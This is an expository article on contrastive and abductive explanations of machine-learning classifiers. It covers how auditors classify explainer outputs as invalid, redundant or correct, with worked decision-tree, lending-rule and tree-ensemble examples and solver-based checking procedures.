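# Correct, weakly correct and redundant contrastive explanations: how explainers of classifiers are audited

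## What a contrastive explanation claims, and the verdicts an auditor can reach

A contrastive explanation of a classifier's decision is a set of input features whose values could have been changed to produce a different decision. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan. "Income and length of employment" is a contrastive explanation of the refusal if some other combination of income and employment length would have changed the result while everything else on the form stayed the same. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people, have written programs that compute such sets. Auditing one of these programs means checking whether the sets it returns have the properties that the definition requires.

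A classifier here is a function that assigns every possible input to one of a fixed list of classes. Decision trees, random forests and neural networks can all be classifiers. An input x = (x₁, …, xₘ) is a list of values, one for each feature, and κ(x) is the class that the classifier κ gives it. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, also requires that κ not be constant, since a classifier that gave every input the same class would leave nothing to contrast. An instance is a particular input v = (v₁, …, vₘ) together with its class c. An explainer is a program that takes a classifier and an instance and returns an explanation of the decision.

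Most popular explainers are heuristic. They sample the classifier's behaviour around the instance and report which features seem to matter. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) complains that they can return an explanation equally consistent with an approved loan and a declined one. Logic-based explainers instead translate the classifier into formulas and reason about every input it could receive. They define an explanation exactly, so an output that doesn't meet the definition is a bug, provided that the auditor and the programmer are using the same definition. Marques-Silva observes that the formal guarantees of such explainers only matter if somebody can check the implemented programs for bugs.

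### "Why?" and "why not?"

An abductive explanation answers "why this class?", as when a loan applicant asks "Why did I get the loan?" It is a set of features whose present values guarantee the class whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation answers "why not another class?", as when an applicant asks "Why didn't I get the loan?" It names features that, if changed, could produce another class.

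The idea of a contrastive question comes from philosophy and psychology. Miller (2017) reviewed that literature in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and reported that people tend to ask why an event P happened rather than Q, not just why P happened. P is the "fact" and Q, which is often unspoken, is the "foil". In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) gave this account the formal definition that logic-based explainers use.

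In Miller's account, the person asking usually has one particular foil in mind, and the answer depends on it. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would account for either. The formal definition instead uses the broadest foil, which is any class other than the one received. With two classes this makes no difference. With three, say "approved", "referred" and "refused", an explanation can meet the definition by naming a change that would move a refused applicant to "referred", even though the applicant had asked about approval. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the question about one chosen class as a separate, more general case.

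Their running example is a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. It has four features: whether the author is known, whether the text starts a new thread or follows up an old one, whether it is long or short, and whether the user is at home or at work. The tree predicts "skips" for every long text and for a short follow-up by an unknown author. It predicts "reads" for all other short texts. For example, it predicts "reads" for a short text by a known author that starts a new thread and reaches the user at work. A contrastive explanation has to answer why the prediction is not "skips". One answer is the length, because changing only the length would change the prediction to "skips". Another, less obvious answer is the author and the thread together, because a short follow-up by an unknown author also gets "skips" and neither change is enough alone.

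For the same text, the values "short" and "new thread" guarantee "reads", so length and thread form an abductive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues inspected the tree and called this the only one. That seems to be a mistake, because "short" and "known author" also guarantee "reads", whether the thread is new or a follow-up. Such a mistake in a tree with only four features suggests that an auditor needs a definition a machine can check.

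### The definitions

Let Y be the set of features that an explainer names. The condition for a weak contrastive explanation, which the papers abbreviate as WCXp, is:

WCXp(Y): ∃x [ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c ]

A set of features Y is valid if at least one input x agrees with the instance on every feature outside Y and the classifier gives x a class other than c. Such an input is called a witness.

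The formula requires only one witness, so many other combinations of values for the named features may leave the class unchanged. Some researchers think that an explanation should guarantee the change, and a few use the word "validity" for other properties. The formula fixes only the features outside Y, and some features in Y may also keep their old values. Y lists features without the new values that would bring about the other class, which an applicant would need to act on the explanation. Those values are in the witness, so an explainer that returns only Y omits them.

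The papers reserve the unqualified name "contrastive explanation", or CXp, for a set that satisfies a further condition:

CXp(Y): WCXp(Y) ∧ ∀Y′ ⊊ Y [ ¬WCXp(Y′) ]

In words, Y is a weak contrastive explanation and no proper subset of Y is one. "Proper" is needed because every set is a subset of itself, so without it no set could meet the condition. A set that meets the condition is called subset-minimal, also commonly called irreducible.

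A subset-minimal set is not always the smallest. In the reading example, {length} has one feature and {author, thread} has two, but both are subset-minimal, because dropping either the author or the thread from the larger set leaves a set with no witness. An explainer can therefore return {author, thread} under this definition. That answer would be an error only if the explainer guaranteed the smallest set, which is a stronger guarantee and often takes more computation to meet.

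The abductive pair has the same structure. For a set of features X, the weak version (WAXp) and the subset-minimal version (AXp) are:

WAXp(X): ∀x [ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X) → κ(x) = c ]

AXp(X): WAXp(X) ∧ ∀X′ ⊊ X [ ¬WAXp(X′) ]

The first line means that every input that agrees with the instance on the features in X gets class c. The second means that no proper subset of X has this property. An abductive explanation thus lists features to hold fixed and covers all the inputs that remain, whereas a contrastive explanation lists features that may change and requires only that at least one suitable input exists. A precise duality links the two kinds, but an auditor can judge a contrastive explanation without computing any abductive one.

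### Three verdicts, and a word with two uses

Given a classifier, an instance and a set Y, an auditor can reach exactly one of three verdicts:

- **Invalid.** Y has no witness. No change to the named features alone alters the class, so the explanation is false.
- **Redundant.** Y has a witness, but so does some proper subset of Y. The explanation is true, yet at least one of the named features is unnecessary.
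- **Correct.** Y has a witness and no proper subset of Y has one.

"Weakly correct" means the same as "valid". It covers both correct and redundant explanations, so it is not a fourth verdict. A redundant explanation is weakly correct but not minimal. Someone who knows only that an explanation is weakly correct knows that it has a witness, but not whether all of its features are needed.

Papers do not always use "weak" in the same sense. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls a set weak when it is "not necessarily irreducible", so an irreducible set can also be weak. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) at one point calls an abductive set weak only if it is not minimal, though "redundant" is a clearer word for that. For contrastive explanations, the same paper returns to the inclusive sense and defines a CXp as a weak CXp that is also subset-minimal.

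We should keep the inclusive sense of "weak", partly because audit tables depend on it. A 2025 audit of PyXAI, a library that computes explanations for tree-based classifiers, prompted its developers to publish a reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. The reply refers to a column of the audit headed "WCXp ∧ ¬CXp", which gives the share of contrastive outputs that are redundant, meaning weak explanations that are not minimal. If "weak" already meant "not minimal", the second half of the heading would add nothing. The audit's results for abductive explanations have one column for sets that fail even the weak condition and another for sets that meet it without being minimal, so a reader can tell false explanations from redundant ones.

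### All eight subsets of a small example

A classifier with three features is small enough for an auditor to judge every possible explanation by hand. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use one in which each feature is 0 or 1, and the class is 1 when (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ holds, and 0 otherwise. The full list of inputs and classes is short:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Class |
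|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 |
| (0,0,1) | 1 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 |

The classifier assigns class 0 to the instance (1,0,0), and the explainer has to explain why it did not assign class 1. The explainer could return any of the eight subsets of the three features. To judge a subset, the auditor lists the inputs that differ from (1,0,0) only in that subset's features and looks up their classes.

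| Named features | Inputs within reach | Witnesses (class 1) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | only (1,0,0) itself | none | invalid |
| {1} | (0,0,0) | none | invalid |
| {2} | (1,1,0) | (1,1,0) | correct |
| {3} | (1,0,1) | (1,0,1) | correct |
| {1,2} | (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,1,0) | (1,1,0) | redundant: {2} is enough |
| {1,3} | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,0,1) | (0,0,1), (1,0,1) | redundant: {3} is enough |
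| {2,3} | (1,1,0), (1,0,1), (1,1,1) | all three | redundant: {2} or {3} is enough |
| {1,2,3} | all seven other inputs | the five inputs of class 1 | redundant: {2} or {3} is enough |

The empty set is invalid for every classifier and every instance, because the only input that agrees with the instance on all features is the instance itself. The set {1} is invalid for this classifier because feature 1 already has the value that the conjunction "x₁ and x₂" needs, so changing it to 0 cannot move the input into class 1. The sets {2} and {3} are both valid. Setting x₂ to 1 completes the conjunction and gives the witness (1,1,0), while setting x₃ to 1 satisfies the other half of the rule and gives the witness (1,0,1). Both sets are also correct, because their only proper subset is the empty set, which is invalid.

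In the row for {1,2}, the only witness is (1,1,0), in which feature 1 keeps its original value. The set is valid because the definition allows a named feature to stay the same, and it is redundant because feature 1 does not need to change. Someone following the explanation could change feature 1, feature 2 or both, and two of these three changes leave the class at 0.

The set {2,3} is redundant, even though every possible change to its features gives class 1. Minimality depends only on whether a smaller set has a witness, and {2} has one. The same set {2,3} is also the only abductive explanation of this decision. While x₂ and x₃ both stay at 0, the class is 0 whatever x₁ is, but fixing only one of them is not enough. An explainer that returns {2,3} has therefore given a correct answer to "why class 0?" but a redundant answer to "why not class 1?", so an auditor who confused the two questions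 would get the verdict wrong.

Verdicts also depend on the instance. The same classifier also assigns class 0 to the input (0,0,0). Setting x₃ to 1 still gives class 1, so {3} is still correct. Changing x₂ alone now leads to (0,1,0), which has class 0, so {2}, which was correct at (1,0,0), is invalid here. The set {1,2} was redundant at (1,0,0) but is correct at (0,0,0), because its witness (1,1,0) now differs from the instance in both x₁ and x₂, and neither {1} nor {2} has a witness of its own.

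## Why validity and minimality are separate requirements

A correct contrastive explanation must be both valid and minimal. Neither condition is very useful alone, because adding features to a valid explanation never makes it invalid. Suppose x is a witness for Y, meaning that it matches the instance on every feature outside Y but is classified differently. If Y′ contains Y, every feature outside Y′ is also outside Y, so x is a witness for Y′ too. Validity is therefore monotone, and Marques-Silva notes that this holds whatever function the classifier computes. Every subset of an invalid set is also invalid, since a valid subset would make the whole set valid.

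The set of all features is a valid explanation of every decision made by a classifier that isn't constant. No feature has to keep its value, so any input of another class is a witness, and such a classifier has at least one. But this explanation gives the applicant almost no information, because it means only that some change to the form would have changed the decision. An explainer that ignored its input and always returned the full list of features would get a perfect score in an audit of validity alone.

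An audit of the second condition alone would be just as easy to pass. Every invalid set meets that condition, since none of its subsets has a witness either. Every set of one feature also meets it, valid or not, because its only proper subset is the empty set. An explainer could therefore pass every time by naming one feature at random. In the three-feature example, {1} would pass even though it is invalid.

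Validity and minimality are both yes-or-no conditions, but an auditor has only three verdicts to choose from instead of four, because monotonicity rules out an invalid set with a valid proper subset. Monotonicity also makes minimality easier to check. If a proper subset of Y is valid, so is every subset of Y that contains it, including at least one that lacks only a single feature of Y. An auditor therefore needs to check only the subsets that lack one feature. For a set of ten features, that means 10 checks instead of 1,023.

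### What each error costs the person who gets the explanation

The three-feature classifier can be read as a toy lending rule. Features 1, 2 and 3 are whether an applicant has a permanent job, a guarantor and a house, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The bank lends to anyone who has a house, or who has both a permanent job and a guarantor. It refuses an applicant who has only a permanent job, which is the instance (1,0,0).

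If the explainer returns {job}, the explanation is invalid, because her job already counts in her favour. She may spend months finding a different job, apply again and be refused again. She can't tell from the explanation alone that it is wrong, because an invalid one-feature explanation looks the same as a valid one.

If the explainer returns {job, guarantor}, the explanation is redundant, because a guarantor would be enough. The applicant may waste effort on her job, or give up because two changes seem out of reach. She may also read the explanation as a list of things to change. If she changes both, she has a guarantor but no permanent job, so her application becomes (0,1,0) and the bank refuses her again.

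A correct explanation cannot mislead her in this way when each feature has only two values. Every witness for a correct set differs from the instance in every named feature, because a witness that kept one of the old values would also be a witness for the set without that feature, and the set would not be minimal. With two values per feature, there is only one way to change all the named features, so that change must produce the other class. When features have many values, as income does, the applicant knows that each named feature has to change, but not to what.

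A surplus feature matters more in a short explanation than in a long one, and contrastive explanations tend to be short. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) computed every abductive and contrastive explanation for the instances of six datasets in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, the conference version of their paper on "why?" and "why not?". The datasets included census records, loans and criminal reoffending, and the classifiers were ensembles of small decision trees. Contrastive explanations averaged 1.4 to 3.6 features, depending on the dataset, and abductive ones averaged 1.9 to 7.5. They suggest that people may prefer contrastive explanations because shorter explanations are easier to interpret, but they did not test this.

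Redundancy is the milder error, partly because it is easier to repair. A valid but redundant set can be made correct by dropping its unnecessary features. An invalid set contains no correct explanation, so repairing it requires adding features, and the explanation does not indicate which ones.

A redundant explanation can still be useful. Suppose that a bank adds an applicant's income in thousands to five times her years of employment and lends at a total of 60. An applicant with an income of 40 and two years of employment scores 50. She could get the loan by raising her income to 50 or by waiting until she has four years of employment, so each feature alone is a correct explanation and {income, employment} is redundant. Yet an income of 45 and three years of employment would also be enough, and that may be the easiest route for her. Minimality counts the features that change and ignores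 how far each one must move. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) identifies the underlying measure as the Hamming distance, the number of features on which two inputs differ. A redundant explanation therefore includes a feature that could have stayed as it was, but changing that feature may still be a good idea.

### Subset-minimal and smallest

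A correct explanation is minimal, but it need not be the smallest. For an applicant who has none of the three things, {3} and {1,2} are both correct. The sizes of two correct explanations can differ by almost the number of features. For example, if a classifier with 100 features gives class 1 when x₁ is 1 or when x₂ to x₁₀₀ are all 1, then an instance whose features are all 0 has two correct explanations, one with a single feature and one with 99.

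An explainer that works by dropping features can end at either kind of answer. Suppose it starts from {1,2,3} for the applicant who has nothing. If it drops the house first, it reaches {1,2} and must stop, because neither feature is enough alone. It can no longer reach {3}, because it has already dropped the house. If it drops the job first, it reaches {2,3}, then drops the guarantor and stops at {3}. Both explanations are correct, and the order in which the explainer tries to drop features determines which one it returns.

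*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference also affects what a logical language can express, not only the choice of algorithm. It studies languages in which users can specify the explanation they want. An earlier language, FOIL, can compare two partial descriptions of an input by whether one contains the other, but the paper proves that no FOIL formula defines a smallest abductive explanation, even when the classifier is a decision tree. Its own language adds a comparison by number of features, and it proves that neither comparison can define the other over decision trees.

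Whether a smaller explanation is better depends on the account of explanation. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held that a claim about what would have happened concerns only the closest alternatives to the actual case. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues apply this view to classifiers, again measuring closeness by the number of changed features, and find that only the smallest contrastive explanations count. For the applicant who has nothing, the house would count because it changes one feature, but the job with the guarantor would not because it changes two. That seems a poor result for somebody who can find a job and a guarantor but will never afford a house. Both explanations meet the definition of a correct explanation.

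*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines a problem whose solution, for a single classified input, is a smallest contrastive explanation. It also defines a variant that looks for short reasons instead, and a seabird example shows the difference. The bird has a beak pouch, a large white body, webbed feet and no grey wing, and one formula classifies it as a pelican. A second formula classifies a bird as a seagull if it has no pouch, a small body, and either a grey wing or white plumage with webbed feet. Changing the pouch and the size is enough to turn this bird into a seagull. The variant also names a grey wing, because that is a shorter reason than white plumage with webbed feet, so its answer, read as a list of changes, includes one that is unnecessary.

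For a single decision tree with two-valued features, an explainer should find the smallest contrastive explanation. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can compute all the contrastive explanations of a decision in polynomial time, so the program can then pick the shortest. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

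### How abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other

The complete list of contrastive explanations of a decision determines the complete list of abductive ones, and vice versa. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and that the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any of its elements would leave it with no element in common with some set in the collection.

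For the applicant with a permanent job, the contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}. A hitting set must contain an element of each, so the only minimal one is {2,3}, which is also the only abductive explanation. Conversely, either feature alone is enough to hit {2,3}, so the minimal hitting sets are {2} and {3}, the two contrastive explanations.

The proof rests on one observation. A set Y is valid exactly when the features outside Y, held at their present values, do not guarantee the class. With F for the set of all features:

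WCXp(Y) ⇔ ¬WAXp(F ∖ Y)

Both sides assert that some input agrees with the instance outside Y and gets another class. The rest takes three steps:

1. A set X guarantees the class exactly when F ∖ X, the set of remaining features, is invalid as a contrastive explanation.
2. F ∖ X is invalid exactly when it contains no correct contrastive explanation. Every valid set contains a correct one, and by monotonicity every set that contains a correct one is valid.
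3. F ∖ X contains no correct contrastive explanation exactly when each of them has at least one feature in X.

So the sets that guarantee the class are the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the subset-minimal ones are the abductive explanations. The other half of the theorem is that the contrastive explanations are the subset-minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations.

Ignatiev and colleagues used older work to give a shorter argument for the hitting-set relation. They treat the instance as a list of statements, one for each feature value, and add the statement that the class is not c, which makes the list contradictory. A minimal group of feature values that still contradicts the added statement is an abductive explanation, and a minimal group whose removal ends the contradiction is a contrastive one. Raymond Reiter had already proved the hitting-set relation for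 such groups in the 1980s, in a theory of diagnosing faulty devices. In Marques-Silva's version of the analogy, the features are the components of a device that has produced an unexpected output, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain that output.

The duality implies that a feature that forms a contrastive explanation by itself must appear in every abductive explanation. It also implies that a feature that appears in no contrastive explanation, such as the permanent job at (1,0,0), appears in no abductive one. Létoffé and colleagues call such features irrelevant.

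Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only the question "why not any other class?". Suppose a bank can approve, refer or refuse, and a refused applicant asks why it did not approve her. If no change to certain features leads to approval, the remaining features still don't guarantee a refusal, because she might be referred. The observation at the start of the proof therefore fails for this question.

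### How an error in one list becomes a different error in the other

Explainers use the duality to find one kind of explanation from the other, so a mistake in one kind can cause mistakes in the other. Ignatiev and colleagues report that no known algorithm lists abductive explanations directly, so programs have to use the contrastive ones to find them. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) also recommends this indirect route for finding a smallest abductive explanation, because it is often faster than a direct search. The lists can be long. For a German credit dataset, Ignatiev and colleagues found an average of 66.8 contrastive and 59.2 abductive explanations per applicant.

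The lending rule is small enough to show the effect of an error in the contrastive list. The instance is again (1,0,0), whose class is 0.

| Contrastive list | Minimal hitting sets | As abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| {2}, {3} (right) | {2,3} | correct |
| {1,2}, {3} (redundant set in place of {2}) | {1,3} and {2,3} | {1,3} does not guarantee class 0; {2,3} is correct |
| {1}, {2}, {3} (invalid set added) | {1,2,3} | guarantees class 0, but feature 1 is unnecessary |
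| {3} ({2} left out) | {3} | does not guarantee class 0 |

In the second row, a true but redundant contrastive explanation produces a false abductive one. It is false because fixing the job at 1 and the house at 0 still allows (1,1,0), which gets the loan. In the third row, a false contrastive explanation produces an abductive one that is true but redundant.

The kind of error changes because every abductive explanation must fix at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. The right condition here is "fix feature 2". The redundant set {1,2} relaxes it to "fix feature 1 or feature 2", which {1,3} meets without fixing feature 2. The invalid set {1} adds a condition, "fix feature 1", that the classifier does not require. Any set that meets all three conditions still meets the two genuine ones, so it guarantees the class, but it may be larger than necessary.

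More generally, if a redundant set replaces a correct one in an otherwise complete and correct list, at least one of the resulting minimal hitting sets fails to guarantee the class. If the correct set stays on the list beside the redundant one, the minimal hitting sets don't change, because any set that meets {2} also meets {1,2}. Adding an invalid set to a complete list never produces a false abductive explanation, but it always removes at least one correct one, as {2,3} disappears from the third row.

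Errors in abductive explanations also cause errors in the contrastive explanations derived from them. If the redundant {1,2,3} replaces the abductive explanation {2,3}, its minimal hitting sets are {1}, {2} and {3}, of which {1} is invalid. An invalid contrastive explanation may therefore result from a failure of minimality elsewhere in the program. An incomplete list of abductive explanations can also produce invalid contrastive ones, and the duality could have revealed such an omission in the reading example. Ignatiev and colleagues wrote that {length, thread} was the only abductive explanation there, which would make {thread} a contrastive explanation. It isn't one, because a short follow-up by a known author still gets "reads".

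Their algorithm for listing both kinds of explanation guards against the error in the second row by checking each hitting set before reporting it. It keeps a list of the contrastive explanations found so far and repeatedly computes a minimal hitting set of that list as a candidate. It then checks whether the candidate's features guarantee the class. If they do, it reports the candidate as an abductive explanation and excludes it from further search. If they don't, the check has found an input of another class, from which the algorithm extracts a new contrastive explanation to add to the list.

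Suppose the list contains {1,2} and {3}, and the candidate is {1,3}. The check fails and returns (1,1,0), which differs from the instance only in feature 2, so the algorithm adds {2} to the list. The only minimal hitting set is now {2,3}, which passes the check, and the search ends with the right abductive explanation. The redundant {1,2} no longer affects the search, but if the program has already reported it as a contrastive explanation, it remains in the output.

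The same check does not help when the invalid {1} is on the list. The candidate {1,2,3} does guarantee class 0, so it passes, and the algorithm reports a redundant explanation as correct. To catch that error, the program would have to drop each feature in turn and test whether the others still guarantee the class.

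## How an auditor tests each property

To judge an explanation, an auditor has to check, for several sets of features, whether the classifier can still give another class if those features keep their present values. With three two-valued features, the auditor can simply check all eight inputs. But thirty such features allow more than a billion inputs, and a feature such as income has too many values to list. Auditors therefore use a solver, a program that either finds an input that meets stated constraints or proves that none exists.

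The test takes a classifier, an instance with class c, and the set Y that the explainer returned:

1. Fix every feature outside Y at its value in the instance, and have the solver search for an input whose class is not c. If there is none, Y is invalid and the test ends.
2. For each feature in Y, repeat the search with that feature fixed as well. If any of these searches finds an input, Y is redundant.
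3. If none of them does, Y is correct.

Because validity is monotone, step 2 needs to remove only one feature at a time. Checking a set of k features therefore takes at most k + 1 solver calls, one for validity and k for minimality. If the set is invalid, the auditor stops after the first call.

In the three-feature lending rule, the bank lends if (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ holds, and the refused applicant is (1,0,0). The auditor tests the set {1,2} with k + 1 = 3 solver calls. The first call fixes x₃ at 0 and returns the witness (1,1,0), so the set is valid. The second call removes feature 2 from the set, which also fixes x₂ at 0. Only (1,0,0) and (0,0,0) remain, both of class 0, so the solver finds no witness and feature 2 is needed. The third call removes feature 1 instead, which fixes x₁ at 1, and returns (1,1,0) again. Feature 1 is therefore not needed, and the verdict is "redundant".

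The auditor could have stopped after the first call, because the witness from that call leaves feature 1 at its old value and is therefore also a witness for {2}. Comparing each witness with the instance takes almost no computation and can save solver calls.

Checking single removals is enough only because the definition requires a single witness. Some researchers instead require that randomly changing the named features alter the class with at least a given probability. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this version is not monotone. In the lending rule, if all values are equally likely, drawing x₂ at random gives the applicant the loan half the time, but drawing both x₁ and x₂ at random gives it only a quarter of the time. With a threshold of one half, {2} therefore qualifies but the larger {1,2} does not. Finding a subset-minimal explanation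 of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method and most researchers doubt that one exists.

### Repairing a redundant set

The same searches can turn a redundant explanation into a correct one. The auditor goes through the named features once, dropping each one if the remaining set still has a witness and keeping it otherwise. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a way to compute a contrastive explanation from scratch, starting from the set of all features. If the auditor starts from the explainer's answer instead, the loop ends with a correct explanation contained in that answer.

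One pass is enough because the set can only shrink. If the loop keeps a feature because the set has no witness without it, the smaller sets that follow have no witness without it either.

Each test must use the set as it stands after earlier removals. At (1,0,0), the redundant set {2,3} stays valid if only feature 2 or only feature 3 is removed. An auditor who tested both removals on the original set and then carried out both would be left with the empty set, which is invalid. The loop drops feature 2, keeps feature 3 because the empty set is invalid, and returns {3}.

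### What each verdict rests on

A witness is a concrete input, so anyone can check it. They compare it with the instance to confirm that only named features have changed, then run the deployed classifier on it. If the class differs, the explanation is valid, even if the solver has bugs or the auditor encoded the classifier incorrectly. A witness for a smaller set of features shows in the same way that the explanation is redundant.

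No single input can show that an explanation is invalid. Even if the auditor tries a million inputs without finding another class, the next input might produce one. The verdict therefore depends on the solver's proof that no suitable input exists, and on how accurately the formula given to the solver represents the classifier. To show that an explanation is minimal, the auditor needs such a proof for every named feature.

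By contrast, an abductive explanation lists values that are supposed to guarantee the class, so a single input that keeps those values but gets another class refutes it.

| Verdict on a set of k features | Evidence if the set is contrastive | Evidence if the set is abductive |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | a proof that no witness exists | one counterexample |
| Redundant | a witness for the set without some feature | a proof that the set without some feature still guarantees the class |
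| Correct | one witness and k proofs | one proof and k counterexamples |

An auditor who reports a false abductive explanation can therefore send the explainer's developers an input that disproves it. No single input can show that a contrastive explanation is false, so the developers have to trust the audit's formula and solver or repeat the work. Checking would be easier if the explainer returned its witness along with the features, because running the classifier on a bad witness would expose the error.

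The solver is the easier of the two to check. *Logic-Based Explainability*, a 2024 survey by Marques-Silva, calls the certification of solvers' answers a hallmark of automated reasoning. A certifying solver writes out its proof, and a separate program checks each step. But the check covers only the formula that the solver received. If that formula misdescribes the classifier, the verdict can be wrong even when the proof is valid.

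### How a tree ensemble becomes a formula

A tree ensemble combines many small decision trees. In a random forest with majority voting, each tree votes for a class. In boosted trees, each tree belongs to one class and adds a weight to that class's total, and the ensemble predicts the class with the highest total.

Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, work through a boosted ensemble of six trees that sorts iris flowers into three species: setosa, versicolor and virginica. Its features are the length and width of the sepals and petals. A length can take any value in a range, but the trees compare it with only a few thresholds. For petal length these are 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85, which divide the range into five intervals. Sepal width and petal width have one threshold each, and no tree uses sepal length. The ensemble can therefore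 distinguish only 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 kinds of flower, and the formula needs to describe only those:

1. Each threshold becomes a yes-or-no variable, such as "petal length is below 2.45". Extra rules keep the answers consistent, since a petal shorter than 2.45 is also shorter than 3.
2. Each leaf of each tree becomes a variable that is true exactly when the conditions on the path to it hold. A further rule makes each tree reach exactly one leaf.
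3. Every feature outside the explanation stays in the interval that contains its present value.
4. For each rival class, the solver looks for the largest possible value of the rival's total minus the predicted class's total. If the difference is positive, the flower that produces it is a witness. If the largest difference is negative for every rival, no witness exists.

Suppose a flower has sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2. The ensemble predicts setosa, with a total of 0.72284. To test {sepal width}, the auditor fixes the other three features. Setosa's total can't change, because its two trees use only petal length. A narrower sepal raises versicolor's total to at most 0.36131 + 0.27994 = 0.64125, and virginica's total stays at −0.41645. These totals are below setosa's by at least 0.08159 and 1.13929, so {sepal width} is invalid. {petal length} is correct.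 With a petal length of 4, setosa's total falls to −0.41527, and the ensemble predicts versicolor, whose total is −0.06659.

Step 4 uses a MaxSAT solver, which maximises a weighted total under logical rules. Researchers also use SMT solvers, which handle the sums as ordinary arithmetic. A SAT solver, which works only with yes-or-no variables, is enough for majority voting because the formula just has to count votes.

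### When the formula is wrong

A formula has to reproduce the classifier exactly, including how it breaks ties. Izza and colleagues use a forest of three trees for the same three species. It gives two votes to virginica and one to setosa for a flower with sepals 5 cm long and 3 cm wide and petals 6 cm long and 2 cm wide. Shortening the petals to 4 cm moves one vote from virginica to versicolor, so each species has one. If the deployed forest awards ties to the species listed first, setosa wins and {petal length} is a correct explanation. But if the auditor's formula requires the new class to have more votes than virginica, the solver finds no witness, and the auditor wrongly calls the explanation invalid.

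The opposite mistake is to count a tie as a change of class when the deployed classifier would keep the old class. This produces false witnesses, which make invalid sets look valid and correct sets look redundant. An auditor will catch them by running every witness through the deployed classifier. A formula that misses real witnesses is more dangerous, because the auditor cannot check a witness that was never found. Explainers can also handle ties incorrectly, as PyXAI did.

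Izza and colleagues also make such a slip in their shortcut for forests with two classes. In a forest of n trees, the shortcut says that class 0 replaces class 1 if it has at least n/2 votes, rounded down. This is right when n is even, because half the votes is a tie and their rule gives ties to class 0. But with three trees, n/2 rounds down to one vote, which is a minority. A program that followed the printed rule would accept false witnesses for any forest with an odd number of trees. The rule should round up instead. Their main experiments with majority voting use 100 trees, so the rounding makes no difference there.

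Rounding the weights can cause similar errors. In the boosted iris ensemble, versicolor fell short of setosa by 0.08159 when only the sepal width changed. If the auditor rounded each weight to one decimal place, both totals would be 0.7, and the auditor would wrongly find {sepal width} valid if the formula counted a tie as a change. Real programs keep many more digits, but a deployed classifier still adds its weights with limited precision, so a solver that adds them exactly can produce a different result when two totals are nearly equal.

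The auditor also has to know how the forest combines its trees' outputs, because assuming the wrong rule means auditing a different classifier. The forests in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, average the class probabilities from each tree instead of counting votes, so Izza and colleagues had to modify the library to train forests that vote. For the flower with the shortened petals, the vote is tied, but the three trees' probabilities add up to 1.05 for versicolor, 1.00 for setosa and 0.95 for virginica, so a scikit-learn forest would predict versicolor.

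### What the tests cost

For a single decision tree, the auditor doesn't need a solver. A set of features is valid if changing only those features can lead to a leaf of another class, and a program can check this leaf by leaf. Finding a smallest abductive explanation is harder than finding a smallest contrastive one. Bassan and colleagues, reviewing earlier results, note that the abductive problem is NP-hard even for a single tree.

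Ensembles are harder to audit. Izza and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set is a correct contrastive explanation of a majority-vote forest is DP-complete. DP problems combine a question of the form "does a solution exist?" with one of the form "is there no solution?" Here, the first question checks validity and the second checks minimality. A method that is fast for every forest is therefore very unlikely to exist.

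Typical forests are still manageable. Izza and colleagues computed explanations on a dual-core laptop for 31 public datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 11 classes. They used 100 trees for majority voting and 50 per class for the other two types, with depths of 3 to 6. The averages were:

| Ensemble | Time for a subset-minimal explanation | Time for a smallest one | Features in each |
|---|---|---|---|
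| Random forest, majority vote | 0.31 s | 1.55 s | 3 and 1.79 |
| Random forest, weighted vote | 3.51 s | 18.10 s | 3.31 and 1.66 |
| Boosted trees | 1.30 s | 4.30 s | 1.88 and 1.52 |

These times are for computing an explanation. Checking one should usually be faster, because the auditor starts with a few named features, while the explainer starts with all of them. On the dataset with 64 features, explanations of majority-vote forests averaged 10.6 features, so a check would need about 12 calls at most. However, most of those calls would have to prove that no input exists, which can take longer than finding one.

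The outcome of an audit also depends on which kind of minimality the auditor tests. For weighted forests, the subset-minimal explanation was larger than the smallest one in 51.1% of cases, so an auditor who required the smallest explanation would have rejected about half of these correct explanations.

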